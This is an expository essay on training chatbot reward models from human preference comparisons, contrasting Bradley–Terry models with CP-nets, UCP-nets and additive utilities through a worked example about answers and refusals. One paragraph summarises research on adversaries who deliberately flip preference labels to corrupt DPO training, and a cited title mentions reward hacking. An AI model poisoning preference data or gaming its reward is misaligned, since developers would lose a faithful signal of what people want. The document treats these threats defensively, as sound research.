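The developer may not notice the mistake, because the linear model predicts 74% of the labellers' choices correctly and even a perfect model would predict only 80%. If refusals made up 1% of the comparisons instead of 10%, the linear model would be even more wrong about refusals, but its overall accuracy would rise to 79.4%, while a perfect model's would still be 80%.

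Adding an interaction term, an extra weight that applies only to long refusals, fixes this. The length weight then becomes +1.39 for answers and −1.39 for refusals, which correspond to 80% and 20%.

Modern reward models compute features from the text instead of starting from a list of attributes. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) describes a typical design, in which a language model without its last layer converts the prompt and reply into a long list of numerical features, and the reward is a weighted sum of these. Developers often train the features as well as the weights. A network like this can represent a preference that reverses, but it needs data that show the reversal. If nearly all of the chatbot's refusals are short, the comparisons contain hardly any long ones, and the network has to extrapolate their reward from what it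 learned about answers.

Fewer than 2% of random pairs in the running example are swaps, and only one in 1,022 is a swap of length between refusals.

But a reward model can also learn from other pairs. About one random pair in eight consists of two refusals of different lengths. A model with the right terms can estimate the effect of length from these pairs while controlling for their other differences. When those differences have little effect on the reward, such a pair provides nearly as much information about length as a swap does, as well as information about tone, sources and other features.

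The advantage of ordinary pairs depends on the model including interaction terms. Nine attributes allow 36 two-way interactions, and a model that omits the one between length and response will assign its effects to something else.

### Inconsistency as a measure of strength

A CP-net learner treats the 20% of unusual answers about length as errors and tries to outvote them. The Bradley–Terry model uses them to estimate how much length matters. Solving the formula for the gap gives

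r(a) − r(b) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the probability of preferring a. A labeller who is nearly always consistent must see a large gap, and one who often changes their answer must see a small one.

| Preference | Chosen | CP-net entry | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm over formal | 62% | warm | 0.49 |
| Long over short, for answers | 80% | long | 1.39 |
| Cited over not cited | 95% | cited | 2.94 |

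The CP-net can't rank a warm reply without sources against a formal reply with them. In the reward model, sources add 2.94 to the reward and warmth adds only 0.49, so the model ranks the formal reply higher and predicts that the labeller will choose the warm one 8% of the time. A majority vote would have discarded this information, which came from the labeller's inconsistent answers.

A labeller who never made a mistake would be ideal for a CP-net learner, but a reward model trained only on that labeller's swaps could not learn the relative strength of the preferences, because every p would be 100% and every gap infinite. In practice, developers penalise large weights to keep them finite. Ordinary pairs can provide some information about relative strength even without noise. If the labeller always chooses a formal reply with sources over a warm one without them, sources must matter more than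 tone.

The inferred reward gap is accurate only if the model's assumption about why labels are inconsistent is correct. If 70% of labellers always prefer a warm tone and 30% always prefer a formal one, pooling their answers gives a gap of 0.85, which suggests a mild preference for warmth that none of them has. By contrast, a labeller who misreads the same refusal every time gives consistent answers, so the model infers a strong preference in the wrong direction.

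### Errors that don't shrink as the gap grows

Under the Bradley–Terry model, labellers very rarely choose the worse reply when the other is much better. But real labellers sometimes click the wrong button or lose concentration, even on easy comparisons. If 10% of answers were flipped at random, in addition to the noise in the model, labellers would still get about 10% of the easiest comparisons wrong.

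| True gap | Better reply chosen, no flips | Better reply chosen, 10% flips | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 60% | 0.40 |
| 1.39 | 80% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 3 | 95% | 86% | 1.83 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 90% | 2.18 |

The better reply wins at most 90% of the time, so no inferred reward gap can exceed ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Large gaps shrink much more than small ones.

Label flips matter most when one attribute should outweigh all the others. Suppose a tenth attribute records whether the stated dose is safe, with a true gap of 6, and the six stand-alone attributes are worth 0.5 each. A safe dose should outweigh all six together, by 6 to 3. If the developer estimates each gap from swaps in which 10% of labels are flipped, the estimates are 2.18 for the safe dose and 2.38 for the six attributes together. The reward model then scores a well-presented reply with a dangerous dose higher than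 a badly presented reply with a safe one.

Christiano and colleagues anticipated this problem. They assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers completely at random, because they thought that people have a constant probability of error even when the difference in reward is extreme. Half of those random answers are right by luck, so their version of the formula is

P(a over b) = 0.9 × (Bradley–Terry probability) + 0.05.

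With the correction, a win rate near 95% fits a very large gap. But the correction needs a good estimate of the error rate and is unstable near the limit. A win rate of 93% implies a gap of 3.8, 94% implies 4.5, and 95% implies an infinite gap. The kidney studies also suggest that the right error rate varies with the question.

Xu and Kankanhalli (2024) show in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* that strong preferences make a model's predictions less reliable even when no labels are flipped. Suppose two good replies have each been compared only with a terrible one, and the first beats it 99% of the time and the second 98%. The model predicts which good reply people prefer by subtracting one large reward gap from another, and small errors in the percentages become large errors in the gaps.

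In Xu and Kankanhalli's example, people prefer the first good reply to the terrible one 99% of the time, but one model estimates this as 98.01% and another as 99.99%. The first model then predicts that people will prefer the first good reply to the second 50% of the time. Xu and Kankanhalli give the other model's prediction as 96%, but their formula gives 99.5%. Measuring the 99% more precisely takes a lot of data, because the terrible reply wins only about one in 100 comparisons. Comparing the two good replies directly would take much less data.

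### Predicting choices and recovering weights

A developer may want a reward model to predict which of two replies people will prefer, or to show how much each attribute matters. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) proves that these goals can require different data. It studies linear utilities in which more of every feature is better, and compares passive learning, where the pairs come from a fixed source, with active learning, where the developer chooses them.

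Without noise, passive data are enough to predict choices on new pairs from the same source. The number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the number of features and roughly in inverse proportion to the error the developer will accept. With noise, this guarantee fails for the Bradley–Terry model and similar ones if the source can be anything, because it might supply only near ties, for which each answer is almost random. Ge and colleagues recover an efficient guarantee by assuming that the pairs are spread out enough that near ties are not too common.

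Ge and colleagues show that passive data can be insufficient to recover a reward model's weights, even without noise. For example, if one reply in every pair is better in every respect, any positive weights predict every label correctly. An earlier result by Zhu and co-authors is more favourable but assumes that the pairs vary enough in every direction of feature space. A dataset without long refusals would not meet this condition if the model had a feature for them.

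Ge and colleagues prove that a developer who can choose the pairs can recover the weights efficiently, with or without noise. Choosing helps because the developer can trade one feature off against another to find the point where the labeller's preference changes. This is easiest when features vary continuously. With two-valued attributes, the developer can offer a limited number of trade-offs, and even error-free answers to all of them only narrow the weights to a range.

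Even with these results, developers need to know about dependencies, because they have to supply the features. A linear utility can include "long refusal" as a feature only if somebody thought of it or the network learned it.

One option is to include every possible interaction and use the data to estimate which ones matter. Without further assumptions, this requires many comparisons, because the estimation error is proportional to d/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons. Yao and colleagues prove that if only k of the features matter, the best achievable error falls to the order of k log(d/k)/n.

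For the running example, a model with all nine attributes and every interaction among them has 511 weights. Only 11 are needed, nine for the attributes and two for the way length and apology depend on the response. If the constants in the two formulas were equal, the sparse method would need about a twelfth as many comparisons. The logarithm similarly reduces the number of comparisons in the tree algorithm's binary search.

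The method that achieves the best rate has to try every set of k features, which is impractical when there are many features. Yao and colleagues show that a penalty on the total size of the weights comes close to that rate if the features in the data are not too strongly correlated. In their experiments on synthetic data and on comparisons of language-model replies, methods that exploit sparsity predicted choices better than the usual methods. But their theory measures error on the pairs in the dataset, so a model could do very well by this measure and still misjudge long refusals that the dataset lacks.

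### Training on wrong labels

Randomly flipping labels shrinks preference gaps but does not usually reverse them. In the length example, flipping 10% of all labels at random would change the win rate of long answers from 80% to 74%, and that of long refusals from 20% to 26%. A model with an interaction term would still learn the right directions. If the same number of flips instead covered every comparison between refusals, which make up 10% of the data, long refusals would appear to win 80% of the time, reversing the preference.

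Researchers often test their methods only on random label errors, which are easier to handle than errors that labellers share. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) follows what it calls a standard protocol, which selects a fixed proportion of pairs uniformly at random and swaps their labels. Good results on that test don't show that a method can cope with labellers who all misread the same type of reply.

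Even scattered labelling errors can substantially reduce performance when the training method is not designed for them. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that PEBBLE, a method for training simulated robots from comparisons, performed 20% worse when 10% of the labels were wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports that the performance of DPO and the related method SimPO fell quickly as the share of flipped labels rose, while several methods designed for noise held up moderately well.

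Xie and colleagues' approach resembles CP-net learning more than Bradley–Terry. They begin with a large set of candidate reward functions and collect answers in batches. After each batch, they remove every candidate that disagrees with any of the answers. They prove that a single wrong answer permanently eliminates the true reward function.

The robust version of the method allows for some wrong answers. If the developer assumes that at most two answers in a batch of ten are wrong, the method keeps every candidate reward function that agrees with at least eight. As long as that assumption holds, it never discards the true reward function. In simulated robot tasks, the method matched or beat leading alternatives when all the answers were correct, and did much better than existing methods when many were wrong.

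The same tolerance could also keep a false reward function. Suppose a labeller who makes no mistakes judges a batch of ten length swaps, nine between answers and one between refusals. A reward function that always favours long replies gets nine right, so it survives if the method allows even one error. Xie and colleagues reduce this risk by asking only about pairs on which the surviving candidates disagree. Here, those pairs are the refusals, so later batches would contain many of them and eliminate the false candidate.

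*When Human Preferences Flip* estimates a separate probability of error for each pair from features such as length. In its experiments, the estimated probabilities clearly distinguished the flipped labels from the others. This should help when labellers make more mistakes on certain types of reply, but a conditional preference can produce much the same pattern of labels. If the reward has no interaction term, the labellers' preference for short refusals looks like a high error rate on refusals. Limiting the estimated error rate to below 50% would prevent the method from attributing the reversal entirely to error, but the method could still disregard most of the evidence for it.

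*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) considers the harder case in which an adversary chooses which labels to flip. It notes that earlier work on training from a fixed dataset mostly dealt with random noise, and proposes versions of DPO that tolerate a limited number of flips wherever they occur. This adversary is similar to the malicious labeller in the CP-net literature, and the same limit applies, since enough well-placed wrong answers can hide a preference completely.

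### Choosing which pairs to label

Reward-model developers can also choose which comparisons to ask labellers for, although they usually choose among replies the chatbot has already written. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different samples of the data and asked labellers about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. They called this method a crude approximation, and it made performance worse on some tasks.

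A more principled approach is to choose the pair whose answer is expected to reveal the most about the reward. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) develops a way to do this for neural networks, where tracking uncertainty about every parameter would take too much computation. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, reduce the computation by estimating uncertainty only in the network's last layer, which has about 512 parameters in their language model. They report consistent improvements over standard methods, but much of their evidence comes from minimizing a mathematical test function, and the language model was very small.

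*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) adds a model of attention. For each question, the robot assumes that the person will consider only certain features and removes the others from the Bradley–Terry formula, so that it doesn't treat the answer as evidence about features the person ignored. A swap has a similar effect without requiring this assumption.

The length example shows when active selection should help. With 1,000 random comparisons, the developer gets about 900 between answers and 100 between refusals. The standard error of the length weight is about 0.08 for answers and 0.25 for refusals. Splitting the comparisons evenly gives 0.11 for both, which cuts the error for refusals by more than half and raises the error for answers only slightly. But a linear model has no separate length weight for refusals, so a selection method that relies on one can't account for this uncertainty.

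The evidence from language models is mixed. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) used actively selected comparisons to train the last layer of a reward model, which then picked the best of eight replies to each prompt. Two larger reward models evaluated the chosen replies. The paper's selection method outperformed selective sampling by a wider margin than it did D-optimal design, a classical approach that chooses data to reduce overall uncertainty in the weights.

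*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) found no consistent benefit from active selection over random selection when training chatbots with DPO on newly generated pairs of replies. The active method chose the prompts on which the chatbot was most uncertain, and then the pairs of replies with the largest difference in implied reward. Each training cycle took about 20 times as long as with random selection. Lee and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's own replies are already varied and relevant enough for random selection to work well.

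Active selection did have one benefit. When one of the smaller models was trained to be harmless, random selection sometimes caused its general abilities to collapse, with an average loss of about 10 percentage points on standard benchmarks under one judge. Active selection avoided this.

The result may not apply to rare conditional preferences. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, on models with up to seven billion parameters, using labels from other AI models. Their method also favours pairs with a large implied gap, whose answers the model can already predict with some confidence. An improvement on long refusals would barely change overall win rates, for the same reason that the linear model's accuracy looked respectable.

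### Preferences that go in circles

A model that gives each reply a single number ranks all replies from best to worst, so it can't represent a labeller who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Zhang and colleagues instead give each reply a list of numbers and calculate a score for each pair from both lists. In the simplest version, each reply is a point on a plane, and the score depends on whether the second point lies clockwise or anticlockwise from the first. Three points spaced evenly around a circle can therefore each beat the next. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which one of the two coordinates is the same for every reply.

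Zhang and colleagues built four datasets of circular preferences from existing ratings of language-model replies. In one dataset, honesty beat truthfulness, truthfulness beat helpfulness, and helpfulness beat honesty. Their model predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly, while Bradley–Terry reward models got between 50% and 63%, which they describe as similar to random guessing. But a ranking can satisfy at most two of the three comparisons in such a circle, so if the test includes all three equally often, no ranking can score above 67%, and some of the Bradley–Terry models came close to that limit.

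On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, the new model averaged 82.3% against 74.9% when both used a small language model, and 91.9% against 90.6% with a larger one. The benefits for chatbot training are less clear. In the final round of one experiment with the larger model, the new method raised the chatbot's win rate against a reference model from 38.6% to 41.5%, but average reply length rose from 1,969 to 3,249 tokens. After a correction for length, the win rate was 39.0%, lower than the 40.4% with Bradley–Terry.

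A reward model that gives each reply a single score can represent conditional preferences, because the score can depend on any combination of the reply's attributes. Zhang and colleagues mention context-dependent judgments as something a single score may fail to capture, but a labeller who wants long answers and short refusals can still rank all four combinations of length and reply type from best to worst. The model needs an interaction between length and reply type to represent that ranking, and its training data must include comparisons between long and short refusals for it to learn the ranking.

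## Turning conditional preferences into a numerical reward

A Bradley–Terry reward model infers the strength of each preference from how often labellers contradict themselves. A CP-net records only which option labellers prefer, not how strongly, so a developer who wants to train a chatbot with one has to get the strengths from another source.

Suitable numbers always exist if the graph has no cycles. Boutilier and colleagues prove this by showing how to build a ranking that fits any given network of this kind. They take an attribute without parents, such as response, and place every outcome that has its preferred value above every outcome that doesn't. Within each of the two groups, they do the same with another attribute whose parents have already been used, and continue until no attributes are left. For the chatbot, this ranks all 512 replies, and the developer can number them from 0 for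 the worst to 511 for the best to get a reward that agrees with every table entry.

Unfortunately, the same proof produces many rankings. The developer can take the attributes in any order that puts response before length and apology, and each of the 9!/3 = 120,960 such orders gives a different ranking. For example, a formal answer ranks above a warm refusal if response comes first, but below it if tone comes first.

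### Two rewards for the same labeller

The two rewards below are less extreme. Each adds up points for the attributes that have the value the labeller prefers.

| What earns points | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | 5 | 5 |
| A length that suits the response | 2 | 2 |
| An apology, or none, to suit the response | 1 | 1 |
| A warm tone | 1 | 8 |
| Each of the other five attributes | 1 | 1 |

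Both rewards match all 11 entries in the labeller's CP-net. Both also rank a warm answer above a formal refusal when all else is equal, as any compatible reward must. But they disagree about whether a formal answer is better than a warm refusal when each has a suitable length and apology and the other five attributes are the same. Reward 1 gives the answer 8 points and the refusal 4, while Reward 2 gives them 8 and 11. The developer could not work out which reward is right even from the labeller's answers to all 2,304 swaps.

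All compatible rewards have the same best reply, a long, warm answer with everything else as the labeller likes it. They can rank the other replies differently, which matters when the best reply isn't available. It also matters in training, because the penalty β for moving away from the original chatbot keeps some probability on worse replies. Suppose the original chatbot writes only the formal answer and the warm refusal, equally often, and β is 2. The ideal solution then gives the formal answer 88% of the time under Reward 1 and 18% under Reward 2. The scale of the reward also matters, since doubling every number in Reward 1 raises the 88% to 98% without changing the ranking.

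### UCP-nets

Both rewards are examples of a UCP-net, a CP-net with numbers in its tables. Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman (2001) introduced the idea in *UCP-Networks*. Each attribute has a table with one number for every combination of its own value and its parents' values, and the reward is the sum

r = f₁(x₁, **u**₁) + f₂(x₂, **u**₂) + … + f₉(x₉, **u**₉),

where xᵢ is the value of attribute i and **u**ᵢ is the assignment of values to its parents. The chatbot's tables hold 22 numbers, compared with 512 for a separate score for every reply. If the worse value in each row scores 0, the developer has to find only 11 numbers, one for each entry in the CP-net.

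Not every choice of numbers fits the CP-net, because changing a parent also changes which row of its children's tables applies. If the chatbot turns a refusal into an answer without changing the length or the apology, it gains the points for answering but may lose points for length and apology. The labeller prefers answers when all else is equal, so the gain has to cover the loss in every case. Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman express this as a condition on each attribute X and its children Y. Whenever x scores at least as high as x′,

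f_X(x, **u**) − f_X(x′, **u**) ≥ Σ [f_Y(y, x′, …) − f_Y(y, x, …)],

where the sum covers all the children and the dots stand for their other parents. The inequality has to hold for all values of the children and of those other parents. They prove that the numbers form a UCP-net exactly when every attribute passes this test. Grandchildren don't appear in it because their tables depend on the child, which stays fixed.

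The response variable has two children with two values each, so it has to pass in four cases, one for each combination of those values. The table shows the effect of changing a refusal to an answer, first with an answer worth 5 points and then with an answer worth 2.

| Length and apology (unchanged) | Length points | Apology points | Total change, answering worth 5 | Total change, answering worth 2 |
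|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, no apology | +2 | +1 | +8 | +5 |
| Long, apology | +2 | −1 | +6 | +3 |
| Short, no apology | −2 | +1 | +4 | +1 |
| Short, apology | −2 | −1 | +2 | −1 |

Length and apology together can lower the reward by at most 3, so answering must be worth at least 3. At exactly 3, the labeller would be indifferent in the last case, so a CP-net with strict preferences requires a value slightly above 3. At 2, the reward ranks a short, apologetic refusal above a short, apologetic answer, which contradicts the CP-net in 64 of the 256 contexts. Such a reward is still rational, and it fits the labeller described at the start whose preferences about response and style formed a cycle.

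Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman also give a quicker test: the smallest gap in the parent's table must be at least the sum of the largest gaps in its children's tables. Here, those values are 5 and 2 + 1. The quick test can reject numbers that are fine. If a suitable length were worth 4 for answers and only 1 for refusals, answering could be worth as little as 2, but the quick test would require 5. The test also works only if the lowest score in every row is 0, a condition missing from the formal statement. Otherwise, the developer could add 100 to both refusal scores in the length table, and every refusal would beat every answer even though the gaps hadn't changed.

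With a UCP-net, the developer can compare any two replies by adding up each one's points, without searching for a chain of improvements. Finding the best reply takes a single pass from parents to children, as in a CP-net.

Brafman, Domshlak and Kogan (2004), in *Compact Value-Function Representations for Qualitative Preferences*, prove that every CP-net without cycles has tables of this kind. Their proof builds on a technique from Domshlak, Rossi and colleagues (2003), *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences*. To find the numbers, the developer treats each one as an unknown and writes an inequality for each requirement. The chatbot needs 14 inequalities: four for response, two each for length and apology, and one each for the other six attributes. A standard linear programming solver can then solve them.

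Any solution counts as correct, so the numbers are again not unique. The smallest whole numbers that work are 3 for answering and 1 for everything else. With these, a refusal beats an answer if both have a suitable length and apology and the refusal is better on four of the six stand-alone attributes. Nobody asked the labeller about that trade-off, which results from the developer's choice of the smallest numbers.

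### Terms that share attributes

A UCP-net is a special case of an additive decomposition, a utility written as a sum of terms that each involve a few attributes. The terms can share attributes. For example, the chatbot's reward could have one term for response and length, another for response and apology, and six terms with a single attribute each.

Gonzales and Perny (2004), in *GAI Networks for Utility Elicitation*, give the exact condition for such a sum to be valid. The person must be indifferent between two lotteries over outcomes whenever each combination of values within a term is as likely in one lottery as in the other. For example, suppose length and apology are in separate terms. One lottery gives equal chances of a short refusal with an apology and a long refusal without one. The other gives equal chances of a short refusal without an apology and a long refusal with one. In both,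 half the refusals are short and half include an apology, so a labeller whose preferences fit the sum is indifferent between the lotteries.

A labeller who wants an apology mainly to soften a short refusal would choose the lottery that pairs the two, and the developer would need a term with all three attributes. Swaps can't reveal this because such a labeller may still prefer an apology in every refusal, with only the strength of the preference depending on length. There would then be no conflict pair, and the CP-net would have no arrow from length to apology. The tables that Brafman and colleagues derive from the graph would therefore leave out a term that the reward needs.

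Gonzales and Perny give a numerical example of this. A person always prefers value b of an attribute to c, and c to a. Suppose a gamble gives b with probability p and a otherwise. The person finds this gamble as good as getting c for certain when p is 0.519, 0.467 or 0.505, depending on a second attribute. The utility of c is therefore closer to that of b in some contexts than in others.

Additive decompositions can also represent preferences whose graphs contain cycles. Another of Gonzales and Perny's examples is a diner whose choices of main course and wine depend on each other, and who wants ice cream after stew. A UCP-net would have to merge course and wine into one attribute, but a decomposition needs only one term for those two and another for course and dessert. However, finding the best outcome then takes more than a single pass, and the time can grow exponentially with how tightly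 the terms overlap.

### Asking how much

Different questions give different amounts of information about the numbers.

| Question for the labeller | What the answer gives |
|---|---|
| Would you rather have a long or a short refusal, all else equal? | The direction of one table entry |
| Would you rather have a formal answer with sources or a warm answer without them? | Whether sources or tone matters more |
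| Would you rather have a long, formal answer for certain, or a 70% chance of a long, warm one and otherwise a short, formal one? | Whether length matters more than 2.3 times as much as tone |
| What chance would make those two options equally good? | The ratio between length and tone |

The last question is a standard gamble. If a suitable length is worth L points and a warm tone is worth T, then, ignoring what all the replies share, the certain option is worth L and the gamble is worth p(L + T). The labeller is indifferent when p = L/(L + T), which is 67% in Reward 1, where length is worth 2 points and tone is worth 1.

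Gonzales and Perny find p by repeating a yes-or-no question with a different chance each time. After four questions, at 50%, 75%, 62.5% and 68.75%, the developer knows that p is between 62.5% and 68.75%, so length matters between 1.7 and 2.2 times as much as tone. The chatbot's reward has 11 numbers, one of which can serve as the unit. Finding the other ten requires one gamble each, or about 40 yes-or-no questions in total, in addition to the 24 used to find the network.

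These questions are harder because the labeller has to keep three replies and a probability in mind. The method also moves towards the point where the two options are equally good, where people make the most mistakes. If the labeller follows the Bradley–Terry model with the points in Reward 1, the chance of a correct answer falls from 62% on the first question to 52% on the fourth, and all four are right only about 10% of the time. In Gonzales and Perny's full procedure, some steps also use numbers from earlier ones, so an early mistake carries over into later terms.

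They keep the questions manageable by giving the three outcomes the same values for most attributes. If length shares a term only with response, a gamble about length among answers has the same p whatever the layout or sources, so the developer doesn't have to repeat the question for each layout or set of sources. They still require every attribute to be described, because a question about one attribute alone may have no single answer, as in the example with three different values of p.

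In *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, Braziunas and Boutilier (2005) see these complete descriptions as a difficulty and rely almost entirely on local questions, which mention only a few attributes. The two positions are compatible if a local question states the attributes that share a term with the one it is about. In Gonzales and Perny's example, p depends on the second attribute but not on the third or fourth, so the question could omit those two. A few questions about whole outcomes are still needed to put the terms on a common scale.

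Braziunas and Boutilier also ask single yes-or-no questions about gambles instead of searching for an exact p. They start from a probability distribution over the possible numbers and choose the question whose answer should improve the decision most. This seems better suited to noisy labellers, because the developer doesn't need to find the point of indifference.

Often the developer doesn't need exact numbers. Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman describe a method that keeps every set of numbers that fits the labeller's answers so far. For each option, it calculates the maximum regret, which is the most the labeller could lose if the developer chose that option and another turned out to be better. Suppose answering is worth 5 points, a warm tone is worth anything from 0 to 8, and the developer must choose between the formal answer and the warm refusal. Choosing the answer could lose the labeller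 at most 3 points and choosing the refusal at most 5, so the answer is safer. Asking the labeller to compare the two replies directly would reduce the possible regret to zero without measuring tone precisely. Braziunas and Boutilier (2007) extend this approach to additive decompositions in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*.

The calculated regret of zero is only as reliable as the labeller's answer. If tone is worth 1 point but the labeller picks the refusal by mistake, the developer concludes that tone is worth at least 5. The calculated regret is still zero, but the actual loss is 4. Unlike Bayesian elicitation, this method cannot recover from the mistake.

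### Learning the numbers from choices and rankings

Brafman and colleagues built a flight-booking system that learns preferences without asking users to compare gambles. Users first state preferences, such as "British Airways over Air France on morning flights", and can also say that one attribute is more important than another. The system finds a set of numbers that fits these statements and shows the ten flights with the highest scores. If none is good enough, the user picks the best of the ten. That choice adds nine inequalities, and the system calculates new numbers and a new list.

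A full ranking of the ten flights would give the system more information than a choice of favourite. Both take nine inequalities to write down, but the ranking orders all 45 pairs, while the choice orders only nine.

Statements about importance considerably narrow the range of possible numbers. If the chatbot's labeller says that response is more important than tone, a formal answer must score higher than a warm refusal even when the length and apology suit the refusal. Answering is worth 5 points, and switching from a refusal to an answer can lose 3 on length and apology, so tone must be worth less than 2, which rules out Reward 2. Brafman and colleagues prove that such statements never require larger terms if they create no cycles. Larger terms may be necessary if the importance depends on something else, for example if tone matters more than sources only in refusals.

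In tests with simulated users and real flights between New York and Boston, the system identified the user's favourite flight immediately in 73% of cases and within three rounds in 89%. A version with a separate score for each attribute needed many more rounds when the users had conditional preferences. When users gave only part of their preferences at the start, the system found the favourite within three rounds in 76% of cases.

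The simulated users never made mistakes, and their preferences had exactly the structure that the system assumed. If a real user picked the wrong flight, the resulting inequalities might be impossible to satisfy with any set of numbers, which would at least reveal a problem. If some set of numbers still satisfied them, the system would use the wrong numbers without detecting the mistake.

Choices can also show that two attributes belong in the same term without showing which depends on which. If labellers mostly choose long answers and short refusals, the preferred length could depend on whether the response is an answer or a refusal, or the dependence could run the other way. *Learning Probabilistic CP-nets from Observations of Optimal Items* (Bigot, Mengin and Zanuttini, 2014) encounters this problem when learning from lists of items that people chose, such as a shop's sales, and suggests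 extra questions to find the direction. A developer who only wants a reward can skip those questions, because an additive term for the two attributes has no direction.

### Comparing preferences with ethical priorities

Some uses of CP-nets require a number for the whole network instead of one for each reply. In *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making*, Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2018) represent both a person's preferences and a set of ethical priorities as CP-nets. They measure the distance between the two orderings to check whether the preferences are close enough to the priorities. In their experiments, following the priorities did not significantly reduce decision quality as judged by the person's own preferences.

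*On the Distance Between CP-nets* defines a measure of the distance between two CP-nets. *Constrained CP-nets Similarity* (Alkhiri and Mouhoub, 2022) describes it as a generalisation of the Kendall tau distance, which counts the pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. CP-nets leave many pairs unordered, so the measure also needs a rule for pairs that only one of the networks orders. In the example below, such a pair counts as half.

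If only response and length are considered, the labeller ranks a long answer first, then a short answer, a short refusal and a long refusal. These four outcomes form six pairs. If a company prefers refusing to answering but agrees with the labeller about length, four of the six pairs are reversed, so the distance is 4 out of 6, or 67%. If the company instead agrees that answering is better but wants refusals to be long, so that they can explain where to get help, one pair is reversed. The company's network leaves another pair unordered, which counts as half, so the distance is 1.5 out of 6, or 25%.

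Nine attributes give 130,816 pairs to check, so Loreggia and colleagues used faster approximations. They also trained a neural network, CPMETRIC (2018), to learn distances between preferences.

Like the CP-net, a distance of this kind doesn't reflect how strong each preference is. Reversing the preference for cited sources changes the distance by the same amount as reversing the preference for paragraphs, even if the company cares about sources and not about layout. A chatbot could therefore pass a test for being "close enough" and still violate the preference for cited sources.

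### Causes and values

The arrows in all these graphs come from the person's preferences, whatever they happen to be. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, asks which dependencies a person's preferences should have, given what causes what. The arrows in his graphs run from causes to effects. He defines the value of x given y as the extra value that x adds once y is in place,

u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y).

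Vassend's condition is that once we fix a variable's direct effects, its value doesn't depend on anything else in the graph, except possibly its own causes. For example, an antibiotic may relieve symptoms and may cause an adverse reaction. A patient's risk factor for the reaction normally matters when deciding whether to give the drug, but it adds nothing if we already know whether the symptoms will improve and whether the reaction will occur. In Vassend's graphs we fix a variable's children to get this independence, whereas in a CP-net we fix an attribute's parents.

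For the chatbot, this suggests why length depends on response. Both affect whether the reader learns the right dose, and length also affects how long the reply takes to read. Once those two effects are fixed, the value of a long reply should not depend on whether it answers or declines. A developer who drew such a graph could predict some dependencies before asking any questions. They could also doubt answers that make tone depend on whether there is a worked example, if the two share no effect. Vassend argues that the graph also shows which parts of a utility can stay the same when beliefs about causes change, so the developer would not have to start again.

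The graph has to include every effect that two variables share, and this limits its use as a check on labellers. In Vassend's example, someone who learns that orange juice reacts badly with their medicine has to add the side effect to the graph. Likewise, a developer who gets an odd answer about tone and worked examples could add a shared effect, such as whether the reply seems patronising, and the answer would then look reasonable.

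## One-attribute comparisons in training reward models

Most reward models still learn from ordinary pairs, and *VRM* (2026) describes the Bradley–Terry loss as a typical way to train them. But some researchers have borrowed the idea behind a swap, which is to isolate one attribute and see how changing it affects the preference. They first applied it to robots, whose behaviour has a short list of measurable features. Later work applied it to language models, where changing one attribute at a time is much harder.

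### Asking which feature mattered

In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) wanted a simulated car to drive the way its user liked. The user watched two drives, chose the better one, and then said which feature was most responsible for the choice. The researchers supplied seven features, such as speed, distance from other cars and position in the lane.

A choice between two drives carries at most one bit of information, while a choice among seven features can carry up to 2.8 bits. To use the second answer, the program assumes that people usually name the feature that made the biggest difference to the reward:

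P(naming feature f) ∝ exp(β × importance of f × difference in f).

The difference is how far apart the two drives are on that feature, and β measures how reliably people answer. After each question, the program updates a probability distribution over possible feature weights.

Ten students answered 20 of these two-part questions and 20 plain comparisons. The program learned one reward from each set, and the students then compared the resulting drives in ten new traffic situations. They chose the drive based on the two-part questions 74% of the time. Some of this advantage may come from the two-part questions providing twice as many answers.

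A small pilot also estimated how reliably people answered the comparisons, with β at 1.6 for plain comparisons and 5.65 for comparisons with a feature question. On a pair that someone with the lower value gets wrong 38% of the time, someone with the higher value would be wrong 15% of the time. Basu and colleagues suggest that the comparisons with a feature question were easier because the program tended to choose pairs that differed in very few features, which would favour swaps. But most users also felt that naming a feature helped them compare the drives, and the pilot can't separate the two explanations.

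In simulations, the program learned more when people could skip feature questions they were unsure about. But it learned much less when it also tried to predict which questions people would skip and chose its questions accordingly.

Feature questions show which attributes matter, but they are poor at finding parents. A labeller who compares a long refusal with a short one will say that length made the difference, and will say the same about a long answer and a short one. The parent has the same value in both replies in a swap, so its difference is zero and the formula makes it one of the least likely attributes to be named. The reward was also a weighted sum of separate features, so it could not represent a dependency even if someone had pointed it out. To find parents, a developer might do better to ask, "What would have to be different for you to prefer the long one?" A labeller who replies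 "if it answered my question" has named the parent without a binary search, though people can't always explain their choices so clearly.

### Learning from what people don't mention

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, also draw conclusions from what people leave out. If someone says they picked a mushroom for its colour and shape, its weight probably didn't matter. The program can then swap the two mushrooms' weights and assume the person would make the same choice. Suppose two of the chatbot's replies differ in wording, tone, layout and sources, and the labeller says they chose one for its sources. The developer can swap the other three attributes in 2³ − 1 = 7 combinations, so one answer produces eight labelled pairs, including the original.

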